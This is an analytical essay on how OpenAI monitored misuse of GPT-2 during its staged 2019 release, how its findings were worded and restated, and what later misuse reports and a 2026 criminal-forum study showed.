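# What OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-2 misuse in 2019 could and could not show

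## GPT-2 and its four releases in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, an AI research organisation in San Francisco, built it in four sizes and announced it on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had published its earlier models immediately, but at first it published only the smallest GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the larger ones to deceive and abuse others. It released the rest one at a time over the next nine months, ending with the largest on 5 November. Between releases it looked for signs that people were misusing the public versions. It found few, which was one of its reasons for publishing the next version.

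### What GPT-2 is and what a release hands over

Given any text, GPT-2 assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. After "The parcel arrived two days", "late" should get a high probability and "purple" almost none. To generate text, a program picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Generating a paragraph takes about a hundred of these rounds.

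To train the model, a program has it make the same prediction on real text, compares its probabilities with the word that actually followed, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this word would have scored higher. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, reports that the training text was 40 gigabytes from 8 million web pages. OpenAI collected pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points of approval.

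A model's parameters are its internal numbers, and its weights are the values those numbers hold after training. The four sizes of GPT-2 are named for their parameter counts, so 124M has 124 million parameters and 1.5B has about 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, explains that larger models tend to generate coherent text more reliably, which is why OpenAI worried more about them. Even the largest model produced reasonable samples only about half the time on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. Anyone who wanted a convincing page usually had to generate several and choose one.

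The weights are stored in an ordinary file, and OpenAI released each stage by putting such a file online. In a thread about the May release on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a user gave the size of the 355M file as 1.5 gigabytes, which is roughly what 355 million numbers take up at four bytes each. OpenAI's first instructions included one command to download the file, another to install some free software, and a third to start generating text, with a warning that the samples were unfiltered and might be offensive.

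After the download, GPT-2 runs on the user's own computer, and OpenAI has no further part in what happens. The file contains no program that could report how the model is used, and the model works without an internet connection. Users can also pass the file on. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others, offers the 355M weights for download itself, so new users can get them without contacting OpenAI's servers. In the spring of 2019 a developer named Adam King opened Talk to Transformer, a website where visitors could try the released models in a browser. Their prompts went to King's site, not to OpenAI.

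A hosted model, unlike a downloaded one, stays on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every request and can log it. In 2019 OpenAI came closest to this with its research partners, some of whom used the larger models through what Solaiman and colleagues call a secure sampling interface. The standard agreement also required partners to report on their work every four weeks, while people who downloaded a released model did not have to report to OpenAI.

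People who had a released model could also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts so that it writes in a similar style. Fine-tuning follows the same procedure as the original training but starts from finished weights, so it needs far less computing. OpenAI said in February that it could fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and then generate new ones for a chosen product category and star rating.

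Outsiders soon fine-tuned GPT-2 without OpenAI's help. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019), by the writer Gwern Branwen, describes one case in detail. OpenAI had released no fine-tuning code and declined to provide any when asked, so Branwen used code by a programmer known as nshepperd. The training text was about three million lines of verse from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books. After a few days of training on ordinary graphics cards, the 124M model generated passable poems. The 355M and 774M models only just fitted on consumer cards during fine-tuning, and for the 1.5B model Branwen and a collaborator had to borrow specialised processors. The procedure is not specific to poetry, and this case is publicly known because Branwen chose to write it up.

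### The four misuses OpenAI named

In February OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could imagine, and allowed for others that it could not yet anticipate. People might:

- generate misleading news articles;
- impersonate others online;
- automate the production of abusive or faked posts for social media;
- automate the production of spam and phishing messages, the latter being messages that trick readers into handing over passwords or money.

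People did all of these things long before 2019, by hand or with crude templates, but OpenAI worried that they were becoming cheaper. It wrote that GPT-2, together with earlier results on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that technology was "reducing the cost of generating fake content and waging disinformation campaigns". A filter can learn to recognize a sentence that a spammer sends ten thousand times, but a language model can word each message differently. Fine-tuning can also teach the model to imitate a particular style. Branwen mentions Facebook Messenger logs among the texts on which people had already fine-tuned GPT-2, and an impersonator could do the same with somebody else's messages. In all four cases the text itself may look innocent, since a made-up news story, for example, can be a writer's exercise or a fraud depending on what its author does with it.

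OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger models, along with the training data and the training code. It knew that some researchers could reproduce its results, but argued that withholding this material would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right.

In a Hacker News thread in May, one commenter wrote that running a propaganda department used to take a government or a large news organisation, but that an anonymous forum such as 4chan could now do it. Another thought OpenAI was naive, since the states behind much online trolling could surely build something as good as GPT-2 themselves. Both may be right, because withholding the model hinders groups that cannot build their own but does little to stop those that can.

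### The four stages

| Stage | Old name | Released in 2019 | Weeks since the stage before | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 14 February | – | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| 355M | 345M | Between 1 and 5 May | About 11 | Sample outputs of all four sizes, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| 774M | 762M | 20 August | 15 to 16 | First version of the report, a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
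| 1.5B | 1.5B | 5 November | 11 | Updated report, a stronger detector |

The final release came on Tuesday, 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019), published that day. The 355M model must have come out in the first days of May, although Solaiman and colleagues write of a "mid-May release". OpenAI's own timeline puts the release in May, and in the update announcing the model, OpenAI said that its staff would be at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the following week. ICLR opened on 6 May that year. Packt Hub's *OpenAI* (2019), a short news item, covered the release on 7 May, and the *'GPT poetry' directory* on Branwen's website lists a file of 5,000 verse samples from the fine-tuned 355M model under the date 13 May.

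The first pause lasted about eleven weeks, not thirteen. The difference matters a little because Solaiman and colleagues tie one of their observations, that online talk of misusing GPT-2 had died down, to the date of the release that ended the pause.

OpenAI first announced the model sizes as 117M, 345M, 762M and 1.5B. By August it was using new figures. According to a note in *gpt-2*, OpenAI's online code repository, the original parameter counts were wrong. The models themselves did not change. OpenAI mostly kept the name 1.5B for the largest, although its August post also gave the figure of 1558M. Anything written in spring 2019 about "the 345M model" therefore refers to the model now called 355M.

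From May onwards, the public could also read samples from the models OpenAI was still withholding. The dataset of outputs contained around 250,000 samples for each combination of model size and sampling setting, and OpenAI meant it to help researchers study detection and bias. Readers could judge how the 1.5B model wrote, but they could not prompt or fine-tune it themselves.

New releases spread fast. One user in the Hacker News thread, who was already building a chat bot on the smaller model, switched it to the 355M version and reported there that replies took about three times as long. A developer cannot recall such copies, whatever it learns later.

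### What the pauses were for

OpenAI did not lay out this sequence in advance. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and it wrote in the instructions for the first model that it was still considering whether to release the larger ones. It introduced the term "staged release" in its May update, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The purpose was to give people time to assess the models' properties, discuss their implications for society, and "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would use findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. They also hoped the delay would give the public time to become a little less trusting of what they read.

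Pausing between releases gives people time for discussion even if nobody monitors what users do, but learning from one release before deciding on the next requires somebody to look for its effects during the pause, in places where they would show.

The May update also set out what OpenAI had weighed in deciding to release the 355M model. It called these "some of the factors", so the list may be incomplete:

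- how easily various users could get coherent text out of models of different sizes;
- the role of humans in generating the text;
- how likely others were to replicate and publish such models, and when;
- "evidence of use in the wild and expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses";
- demonstrations that a particular use was feasible, OpenAI's generator of Amazon reviews being one;
- how strong the demand was for beneficial uses;
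- the views of stakeholders and experts.

OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor, and it wrote that it remained uncertain about some of them. Only the fourth factor could reflect misuse that had already happened. It combines evidence of use in the wild, such as a post, tool or website that someone has seen, with inferences about unobservable uses. Those inferences are judgements about what is probably happening out of sight, and they have to rest on what experts know about the people who might want such a tool. By wording the factor this way, OpenAI acknowledged as early as May that its own observation would miss part of what people did with GPT-2.

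OpenAI based its May decision to release the 355M model mainly on two judgements. It judged that the model was riskier than the 124M but substantially less risky than the 1.5B, and it believed that many actors could already train something comparable, so withholding the model would have gained little. The lack of observed misuse was a smaller factor, and someone who accepted both judgements could have supported the release without any monitoring.

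By August, OpenAI was giving observation a larger role. When it released the 774M model, it said that it planned to publish the largest model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could plausibly change this. OpenAI would base its decision partly on how people used the 774M model, but it did not say how much malicious use, or what kind, would make it stop the release.

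No such change came, and eleven weeks later OpenAI released the 1.5B model. In the accompanying report, Solaiman and colleagues listed "minimal evidence of misuse" among the reasons OpenAI had felt confident publishing both the 774M and 1.5B models. They also cited what they had learned about beneficial uses, the work with partners and the discussions about publication norms, but only the finding about misuse directly addressed the concern OpenAI had raised in February. The people who reported that finding could not see what users did with the files they had downloaded, yet it helped justify a release that nobody could undo.

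## What counts as misuse: talk, plans, tools, use and harm

During 2019 OpenAI described its findings on GPT-2 misuse in several different ways. Most of the descriptions are in the report by Solaiman and colleagues, and the rest are in the post OpenAI published with the 1.5B model on 5 November. Some concern what people wrote on forums and others what people did, and OpenAI did find some of the things it was looking for. The descriptions therefore do not amount to a single finding that nobody had misused the model.

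Misuse here means using the model to deceive, defraud or abuse somebody. Several steps lie between having the idea and hurting someone, and a search can come up empty at one step and not at another. Take a person who wants to trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords:

- Talk: the person writes on a forum that GPT-2 would be good at phishing emails.
- Plan: the person says what they mean to do, for instance which bank they will imitate and how they will get the addresses.
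- Tool: the person writes a program that has GPT-2 word the emails, fine-tunes the model on the bank's real emails, or gives other people the code for doing so.
- Use: the emails reach customers, who take them for messages from the bank.
- Harm: some customers lose money, and somebody can put a figure on the loss.

Only use and harm fit the definition of misuse. Talk, plans and tools are signs that misuse may be coming, though most talk doesn't lead to it. Use can also begin without any of these signs. Someone could paste the opening of a bank's email into Talk to Transformer and copy out the continuation without building a tool or having any reason to mention it on a forum. So use may already be happening even if a search finds no plans or tools.

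### OpenAI's wordings compared

| OpenAI's wording | Where | Level | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of misuse, which had declined by the May release | Report, on monitoring | Talk | Some |
| "a small number of cases of explicit public plans" | Report, on monitoring | Plan | A few |
| "no clear malicious code sharing" | Report, on monitoring | Tool | None that was clear |
| No evidence of "direct misuse in publicly-accessible forums" | Report, on monitoring | Use | None in forums |
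| No "large-scale misuse" | Report, on monitoring | Use or harm | None on a large scale |
| "minimal evidence of planned misuse" | Report, conclusion | Plan | Little |
| "minimal evidence of misuse" | Report, on the reasons for release | Unclear | Little |
| "no strong evidence of misuse so far" | November post, heading | Unclear | Nothing strong |
| No evidence of "writing code, documentation, or instances of misuse" | November post, below that heading | Tool and use | None |

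OpenAI found both talk of misusing GPT-2 and plans to do so. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage had set off much of the talk and that the people talking knew too little about machine learning to do much. Those are reasonable grounds for discounting talk, but weaker grounds for discounting an explicit plan. Solaiman and colleagues did not describe the plans they had seen, so a reader cannot tell whether these came from a bored teenager or from someone who already ran a spam business.

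OpenAI's null results, meaning searches that found none of what they looked for, concern tools and use, and most of them are qualified. "Clear" leaves room for code that might or might not serve a bad purpose, "sharing" excludes code that its author kept private, and "large-scale" excludes small cases. "In publicly-accessible forums" may mean that nobody was misusing GPT-2 on the forums, for example by flooding them with generated posts, or that nobody on the forums revealed misuse happening elsewhere. On the first reading, OpenAI's statement has no bearing on phishing, because phishing emails are not forum posts.

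A hypothetical case shows how much the qualifiers leave open. Suppose that in July 2019 a man selling phone cases used the 124M model to write forty reviews of his own products, posted them under made-up names, and told nobody. Deceiving his customers this way is plainly misuse. Yet he shared no code, his scheme was small, no forum mentioned it, and nobody had any evidence of it, strong or weak. Every OpenAI statement in the table would still have been true.

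The last two rows come from the same paragraph of the November post, but one is stronger than the other. In the heading, OpenAI said only that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Below it, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no code, documentation or instances of misuse, only some discussion of how GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing. Someone who read only the heading might have thought OpenAI had weak evidence that it had discounted. The post also omits the few explicit plans that Solaiman and colleagues reported. About a week before the post, somebody had submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a government website as public opinion on Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. OpenAI's statement about instances can therefore be true only if it had not seen these comments or did not count them as misuse.

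One report contains both "minimal evidence of planned misuse" and "minimal evidence of misuse." The first phrase is about intentions, but the second sounds like a statement about what people had done. Solaiman and colleagues used the second when they explained why OpenAI had felt able to release the 774M and 1.5B models. Evidence about plans can support a statement about use only if misusers tend to plan in public.

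### The August and November versions

OpenAI published the report twice, in August with the 774M model and in November with the 1.5B model. The August findings could concern only the 124M and 355M models, because the public had not yet had the 774M model for any length of time. The November version repeats the August sentences about forums, plans and code sharing, including the remark that discussion had declined by the May release, so these are not new results from the eleven weeks of public access to the 774M model.

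In November, OpenAI added a section on the threat landscape for the 1.5B model. Like the post, it said that some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, which earn little per message and depend on volume, but that OpenAI had seen no progress beyond discussion. OpenAI now also used what it had seen people post to support an estimate of the threat. It thought less skilled misusers were a less immediate threat than it had believed, though it acknowledged that sophisticated criminals or states might be operating undetected.

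The old and new passages are a little hard to reconcile, because Solaiman and colleagues mention explicit public plans in one and nothing beyond discussion in the other. Both can be true if the plans concerned something other than spam and phishing, or if OpenAI counted a posted plan as discussion. In the second case, "discussion" covers both talk and plans, although someone who asks for advice on a campaign they have already designed is much closer to misuse than someone who remarks that one would be possible.

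### How the press restated the finding

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), published on 29 August, summarises the report as finding that, after careful monitoring, OpenAI "had not yet found any attempts of malicious use". This is a stronger claim than anything in the report. Solaiman and colleagues confined their main statement to direct misuse and public forums, whereas "any attempts" also covers phishing emails, fake reviews and anything states were doing, about which OpenAI had made no such claim. The article also leaves out the discussion and the plans, although posting a plan is not quite an attempt, just as criminal law usually treats preparing a burglary differently from attempting one.

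MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI felt it was better to release the newest model because of the lack of misuse attempts and the beneficial applications it had seen. The article's stronger wording makes the step from that finding to the release look easier than it was.

VentureBeat changed the finding in another way. Its article on the August release presented OpenAI's research, monitoring and work with security experts as steps "to establish a lower risk" of misinformation than people had feared in February. It also wrote that OpenAI had "monitored GPT-2 use by people", which could easily have made readers picture something like a bank watching transactions. OpenAI had read what people wrote about GPT-2 in places it could access, but it couldn't see the use itself because the model ran on other people's computers.

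### Cases that are hard to place

Solaiman and colleagues mention several real cases that fit the five levels less neatly than the phishing example, and people could reasonably disagree about how to classify them.

After the first release, programmers built bots that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to Discord, a group chat service, and shared the code openly. These bots post through an account, so GPT-2 can reply in a thread without anyone copying text across. By the levels above, such a bot is only a tool, and whether anyone misuses it depends on where it runs. It deceives nobody in a chat group whose members installed it for fun, but it would mislead everyone who answered it if it posted under an ordinary-looking name in a forum for people with an illness. Solaiman and colleagues thought the potential for malicious use was high, because malicious groups organise on these same services, but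 judged the immediate risk small, since fitting such a bot into a working operation takes time. They could still report no clear malicious code sharing, because the code had no clear purpose either way. Someone who thinks people on a forum have a right to assume they are talking to people would worry much more about the bots.

The work of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies is a harder case. Its Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism partnered with OpenAI to explore how terrorists and extremists might misuse GPT-2 online. Using the same procedure Branwen used for poetry, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The models could generate synthetic propaganda for each position, and the researchers also tested how well software could recognise it.

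Nobody at Middlebury set out to recruit or frighten anyone with the output, so by the definition used here this is research. But a model tuned to write white supremacist propaganda works the same way whether a counterterrorism centre or a white supremacist made it, so someone who worries about dangerous objects, such as pathogen cultures, will worry about both. Intent is still the better rule for counting misuse, since otherwise every study of the danger would add to the count. Based on the Middlebury work, OpenAI wrote that extremist groups can fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse. After that, nobody could explain the lack of known extremist models by saying they were impossible to build.

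Fake reviews raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Solaiman and colleagues cite a team led by David Adelani that used GPT-2 to generate false online reviews with a chosen sentiment, and OpenAI had made a review generator in February. Both systems count as tools. The invented seller of phone cases needs little more than these researchers had, but he posts the results where shoppers will read them.

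Experiments on readers come closer to use. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles that a person had generated with GPT-2 and then selected, to imitate how a disinformation operation might work. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group judged the articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. People believed invented news, which is what a propagandist wants. Few would call the experiment misuse, because its purpose was to measure the effect and the readers were participants in a study. If Kreps and McCain had secretly placed the articles on a working news site for the same purpose, people would disagree about whether it was misuse.

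The last case is a remark by Solaiman and colleagues that they were aware of several governments having experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They did not name the governments or explain what the experiments were for. An army's language school might have been trying out summaries, or a security service might have been trying to recognise or produce propaganda. The experiments could belong at the level of tools, at the level of use, or nowhere on the scale. Even with full details, people might disagree about whether they were misuse, since some regard covert propaganda aimed at an enemy as a legitimate part of conflict and others regard it as deception like any other. OpenAI's tally has no category for these experiments, though they might have been misuse by the best-equipped users.

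### What OpenAI feared and what it met later

In its February list, OpenAI had named misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It could never compare this list with what GPT-2's users did. It was able to do this with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which it hosted on its own servers and opened to developers and researchers from June 2020.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) drew on two years of that experience. By then OpenAI had stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had not anticipated some of these purposes, and it had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common. It gave two examples, spam advertising dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. Spam was on the 2019 list, so the surprise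 was how much of it there was. Racist roleplay was not on the list, and it is another hard case, because a person who does it alone with a model defrauds and deceives nobody. OpenAI was counting breaches of its hosted service's content rules, which is a wider notion of misuse than the one it had worried about in 2019.

According to a footnote in the same post, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short pieces might be the greater risk, such as comments that make a misleading article look popular. Someone searching the web only for machine-written articles would miss machine-written comments under a human-written one.

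Since February 2024 OpenAI has regularly published accounts of the operations it has shut down on its services. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes comment spam apparently from the Philippines, a likely task scam from Cambodia and deceptive employment schemes. The February update, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers several covert influence operations, but its first case studies are romance scams, in which the swindler feigns love for the victim. It also covers fake legal services, as reported in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). Many of these cases could be classed as impersonation, but nobody in 2019 would have known from that category alone to look at dating sites or job applications.

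OpenAI's original fears also came true. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that generated social media comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign reached a wide audience, so the case counts as use without measurable harm. In October 2026 OpenAI reported an Iranian campaign that matches the first item on the 2019 list almost exactly. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators used ChatGPT to refine articles about the US-Iran conflict, and that about a dozen real outlets published nearly 100 of them under seven invented bylines.

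A Russian campaign in the same report had more effect but used the model less for the purpose OpenAI had feared. OpenAI rated it five on a researchers' scale of impact, the second-highest level and the highest it had yet given, because politicians in several countries had apparently responded in public. Yet KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write accounts of their work for their superiors, and that generating fake material was a minority of their use. CNA reports that OpenAI could not corroborate all the claims in those accounts, and that some operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. People can exaggerate their own misuse when they write about it, and boasts on a forum in 2019 could have been exaggerated too.

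These later cases come from much more capable models, and they are only the ones OpenAI detected and chose to publish. GPT-2 could not have written a tidy report to a superior on request, so the Russian case does not show what misuse was possible in 2019. But GPT-2 could produce passable medical spam and short comments, particularly after fine-tuning. With GPT-3, OpenAI could see what its users were asking for, and this is how it discovered that it had ranked the dangers wrongly. It could not see GPT-2 users' requests in the same way, so it had to decide in advance where misuse would appear and what it would look like.

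## What OpenAI monitored and how

OpenAI described its monitoring mainly in a few paragraphs of the November report. In them, Solaiman and colleagues explain where OpenAI looked, whom it was worried about and what it concluded, but they say much less about how it searched.

### Where OpenAI looked

To monitor GPT-2 for misuse, OpenAI read websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It talked to outside security experts and AI researchers, and to policymakers in defence and intelligence. It also used proofs of concept, which are demonstrations that something can be done.

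Reading forums is the only one of these methods that counts as monitoring in the ordinary sense. A security expert may know how phishing gangs work and whether a text generator would save them money, but can report a case of GPT-2 phishing only after somebody has recognised one. Defence and intelligence officials may know more about what states are doing, but often can't disclose it. A proof of concept, such as OpenAI's review generator or the extremist models at Middlebury, shows that a misuse is possible and perhaps what it would look like, but not that anybody is doing it.

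The forums were a better place to look for some of the misuses OpenAI feared in February than for others. People who want to flood comment sections with abuse or spread made-up stories sometimes organise on anonymous message boards. Spammers and phishers trade mailing lists, templates and hosting on forums of their own. By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, so its staff must have read some of the places where the subject came up, but Solaiman and colleagues did not say which.

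OpenAI did not describe searching for text written by GPT-2, so it would have noticed a forum full of GPT-2's output only if someone there commented on it.

### Three tiers of possible misusers

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into tiers by skill and resources, and OpenAI monitored each tier differently. People in any tier might want money, political influence or simply disorder.

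- Low-skilled actors have few resources and may act out of ideology or curiosity. The example given is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Internet trolls sent it offensive phrases until it produced offensive tweets of its own, and Microsoft withdrew it and apologised. GPT-2 does not learn from the people who talk to it, so nobody could spoil it in quite this way, but a troll could still feed it prompts that lead it into abuse.
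- Moderately skilled actors can program and are willing to build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam, a generator of fake news or a bot that posts on forums.
- Advanced persistent threats, or APTs, are highly skilled and well-funded groups with a long-term agenda, often working for a state.

OpenAI relied on the forums to monitor the two lower tiers of actors, because their thinking is often easier to observe and they use forums to coordinate campaigns. It looked for signs that anyone wanted to misuse language models.

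OpenAI had no comparable method for APTs. Solaiman and colleagues thought that these groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and that their behaviour was hard to analyse even with expert help. They wrote that governments and specialist companies were better equipped to track them, and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to this. OpenAI instead supported outside research, including the work at Middlebury and Cornell. That research could teach defenders what to expect, but neither centre was tracking whether a particular state's hackers had downloaded the 355M model. OpenAI therefore had opinions and warnings from others about APTs, but hardly any observations of its own.

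### What counted as a sign

OpenAI looked on the forums for code, documentation on how to run it, and plans. These take more effort than a remark, so they help separate people working on something from people entertaining themselves. Documentation is perhaps the strongest sign of real work, since few people write instructions for a tool they don't expect anyone to use.

This search assumes, as Solaiman and colleagues state, that public discussion is an early indicator of private development. That is somewhat reasonable for beginners. Someone who wants GPT-2 to write scam emails but struggles with the installation or gets incoherent output will probably ask for help on a forum, where any reader can see the replies and other people's requests for the script. The assumption is weaker for a programmer who doesn't need help, and weaker still for a group that employs several such programmers.

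OpenAI's findings cast some doubt on the assumption that public discussion is an early sign of private work. OpenAI saw public discussion in the weeks after February, which should have counted as a warning if the assumption was right. It gave reasons for not treating this discussion as a warning, and its reassuring conclusion depends on those reasons.

### How OpenAI read the talk

Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage, noted that it had faded by the May release, and judged that people who understood so little about machine learning were unlikely to carry out a non-trivial attack. When OpenAI later checked again, it saw no indication that these people had the resources, ability or plans to act. The same passage mentions a few explicit plans, so the later finding must refer to other people or a later date.

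Lack of skill is good evidence against ambitious attacks, since someone who thinks that GPT-2 browses the internet is not going to build a network of automated news sites. But the model took three commands to install and run, and visitors to Talk to Transformer needed none. A person with no idea how the model works could still use it to write fake reviews or harass somebody, and "non-trivial" excludes such cases.

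The decline in discussion is harder to interpret. People may have lost interest, as OpenAI thought and as usually happens once a story leaves the news. Or a few of them may have got the model working and stopped asking questions. The decline came before the public had the 355M model, so it is evidence about the appeal of the 124M model and the publicity around it, not about how forums received the larger versions. Solaiman and colleagues gave no figures, so a reader cannot tell how much discussion there was or how far it fell.

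They did not claim to have ruled out misuse. They wrote that states in particular are difficult to monitor, and that visible misuse might still appear. OpenAI added in its November post that it could not be aware of all threats, and that motivated groups could build such models themselves regardless of what it released.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

An outsider who wanted to repeat or check the monitoring could not do so, because Solaiman and colleagues left out almost everything that describes a search:

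- Which forums and websites OpenAI read. A site like 4chan would fit the description, and so would hundreds of others.
- Which languages it covered. A reader of English-language boards would miss a Russian forum for spammers entirely.
- Which search terms it used, if it searched at all. Someone looking for "GPT-2" would not find a thread about "that AI text generator" or a link to Talk to Transformer.
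- How many people did the reading, for how many hours and over which dates. One employee checking a few boards on Friday afternoons and a team reading every day could both describe their work as close monitoring.
- How many messages they examined, and how many of those concerned misuse.
- Whether two readers judged the same post in the same way. An ambiguous joke about phishing could be talk to one of them and a plan to the other.
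- Whether the method would have caught a case already known to exist.

OpenAI could have run that last check with little effort. Programmers had openly shared their GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord, so OpenAI could have asked a colleague who had never heard of the bots to carry out the usual search and see whether it found them. If it had missed them, a failure to find malicious tools would have been much weaker evidence that none existed.

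There are decent reasons to withhold the names of forums, as academic researchers also do. If a company announces which forums it reads, the people it is watching may leave, and its staff may attract the attention of a hate movement. But neither reason applies to the number of messages, the hours or the dates, which a reader needs to judge how hard OpenAI looked.

### The second account, in 2020

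When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it said it had been monitoring forums and chat groups where people often discuss misinformation tactics, spreading malware and computer fraud. This list is closer to spam and phishing than the one from 2019, but OpenAI did not say whether it had added new places or was describing the old ones differently.

OpenAI reported significant discussion of misuse after the first release of GPT-2, and since then "fewer instances of experimentation and no successful deployments". The discussions again coincided with media coverage. It concluded that low-skilled and moderately skilled actors posed no immediate threat, but that much more reliable language models could change this.

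The word "experimentation" seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier statement, in November 2019, that it had seen no progress on spam and phishing beyond discussion. If there were fewer experiments after the spring of 2019, there were presumably some before, and experimenting goes beyond discussion. The experiments may have concerned other misuses, or OpenAI may have counted a person who posted a few test outputs as taking part in a discussion. "Fewer" may also compare experiments with discussions, in which case the experiments may all have taken place later. OpenAI described none of the experiments, so the sentence supports each of these readings about equally well.

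Successful misuse is also less likely to come to light than failed attempts, which may prompt complaints or frustrated forum posts. A phishing campaign succeeds when its victims suspect nothing, and fake reviews succeed when readers believe they are real. Forum readers could therefore find no successful deployments even if some existed, because those are the ones people have most reason to hide.

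The 2020 account covers APTs better than the earlier one. OpenAI acknowledged that such groups do not usually discuss their operations openly, so it consulted professional threat analysts. They reported no discernible difference, since the release of GPT-2, in the operations that might benefit from language models. Analysts track known groups through their emails, websites and fake accounts, so they can notice a change even if nobody in the group mentions GPT-2. But they see only the operations they have already discovered, and only changes big enough to notice. A propaganda office that replaced five of its ten writers with GPT-2 and kept publishing the same number of articles might look the same to them.

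The analysts also thought that language models might not be worth a large investment for APTs, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models produced better text than existing methods and because techniques for steering the content were immature. OpenAI gave the example of a disinformation bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time. It saves labour, but somebody still has to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. This is a plausible reason for a sensible APT to have waited, but it is a prediction that would have been just as plausible if OpenAI had never monitored anything.

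### A forum study with its numbers published

Later researchers have shown how much a forum study can reveal. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied whether people on criminal forums were adopting newer models, and for what, which is roughly what OpenAI had asked about GPT-2. They used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of posts copied from underground forums and chat channels. It holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years, on subjects including stolen accounts, romance scams and cheating at video games.

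They searched the collection for thirteen terms, including "GPT", "OpenAI", "prompt" and "machine learning". If any post in a thread contained a term, they kept the whole thread, because a reply often makes no sense without the question. They then cut the results to a number that people could read.

| Step | Threads |
|---|---|
| Contained a search term, up to 10 December 2025 | 808,526 |
| Started on or after 1 November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared | 97,895 |
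| Read closely: random sample across forums and dates | 300 |
| Read closely: random sample across topics | 300 |
| Read closely: threads that a language model had picked out | 2,603 |

Two people analysed the threads in the last three rows. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions and spent about five hours on the forums themselves to see the posts in context.

Hughes and colleagues also reported where their tools had failed. Their program for grouping threads by topic produced 122 topics and a remainder that fitted none of them. They checked it on six boards on one site that were known to be devoted to AI, and it put 43.7% of the threads there into the remainder. Their topic counts may therefore miss a large share of the discussion. OpenAI could have made the same kind of check with the Reddit and Discord bots.

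The language model that picked out threads did worse. Hughes and colleagues had it sort all 97,895 threads by how the posters used AI for coding, and it put 97.3% of them under "other". About eight in ten of the remaining threads were relevant, but their specific labels were almost always wrong. A trial on 100 threads had missed this problem because it contained fewer than five examples of the two labels that mattered most.

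The picked threads were also longer and more detailed than the others, but they would have been misleading on their own. Nearly all of them were about coding, which the researchers had asked for, while the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. OpenAI's monitoring may have had a similar bias. If its staff searched for the name GPT-2, they would have found people sharing news articles about it, which would partly explain why discussion seemed to follow press coverage.

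Much of what Hughes and colleagues found resembles OpenAI's reading of 2019. Forum members were excited about chatbots sold as having no safety limits, but they mostly speculated and asked for free access. Novices got little out of the tools, and the researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software vulnerability. From January 2026, many forum members took up AI coding tools, mostly for ordinary programming, and only those who were already skilled got good results.

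But misuse did turn up in trades that were already automated and earned little per item. People were filling spam websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, running social media bots and handling messages in romance scams. One 2023 advertisement offered to make fake nude pictures of any woman for a dollar each. These uses were similar to what OpenAI had worried about in 2019, but the people behind them belonged to communities that made money from spam and petty fraud. Monitoring only disinformation and hate forums would have missed most of this misuse.

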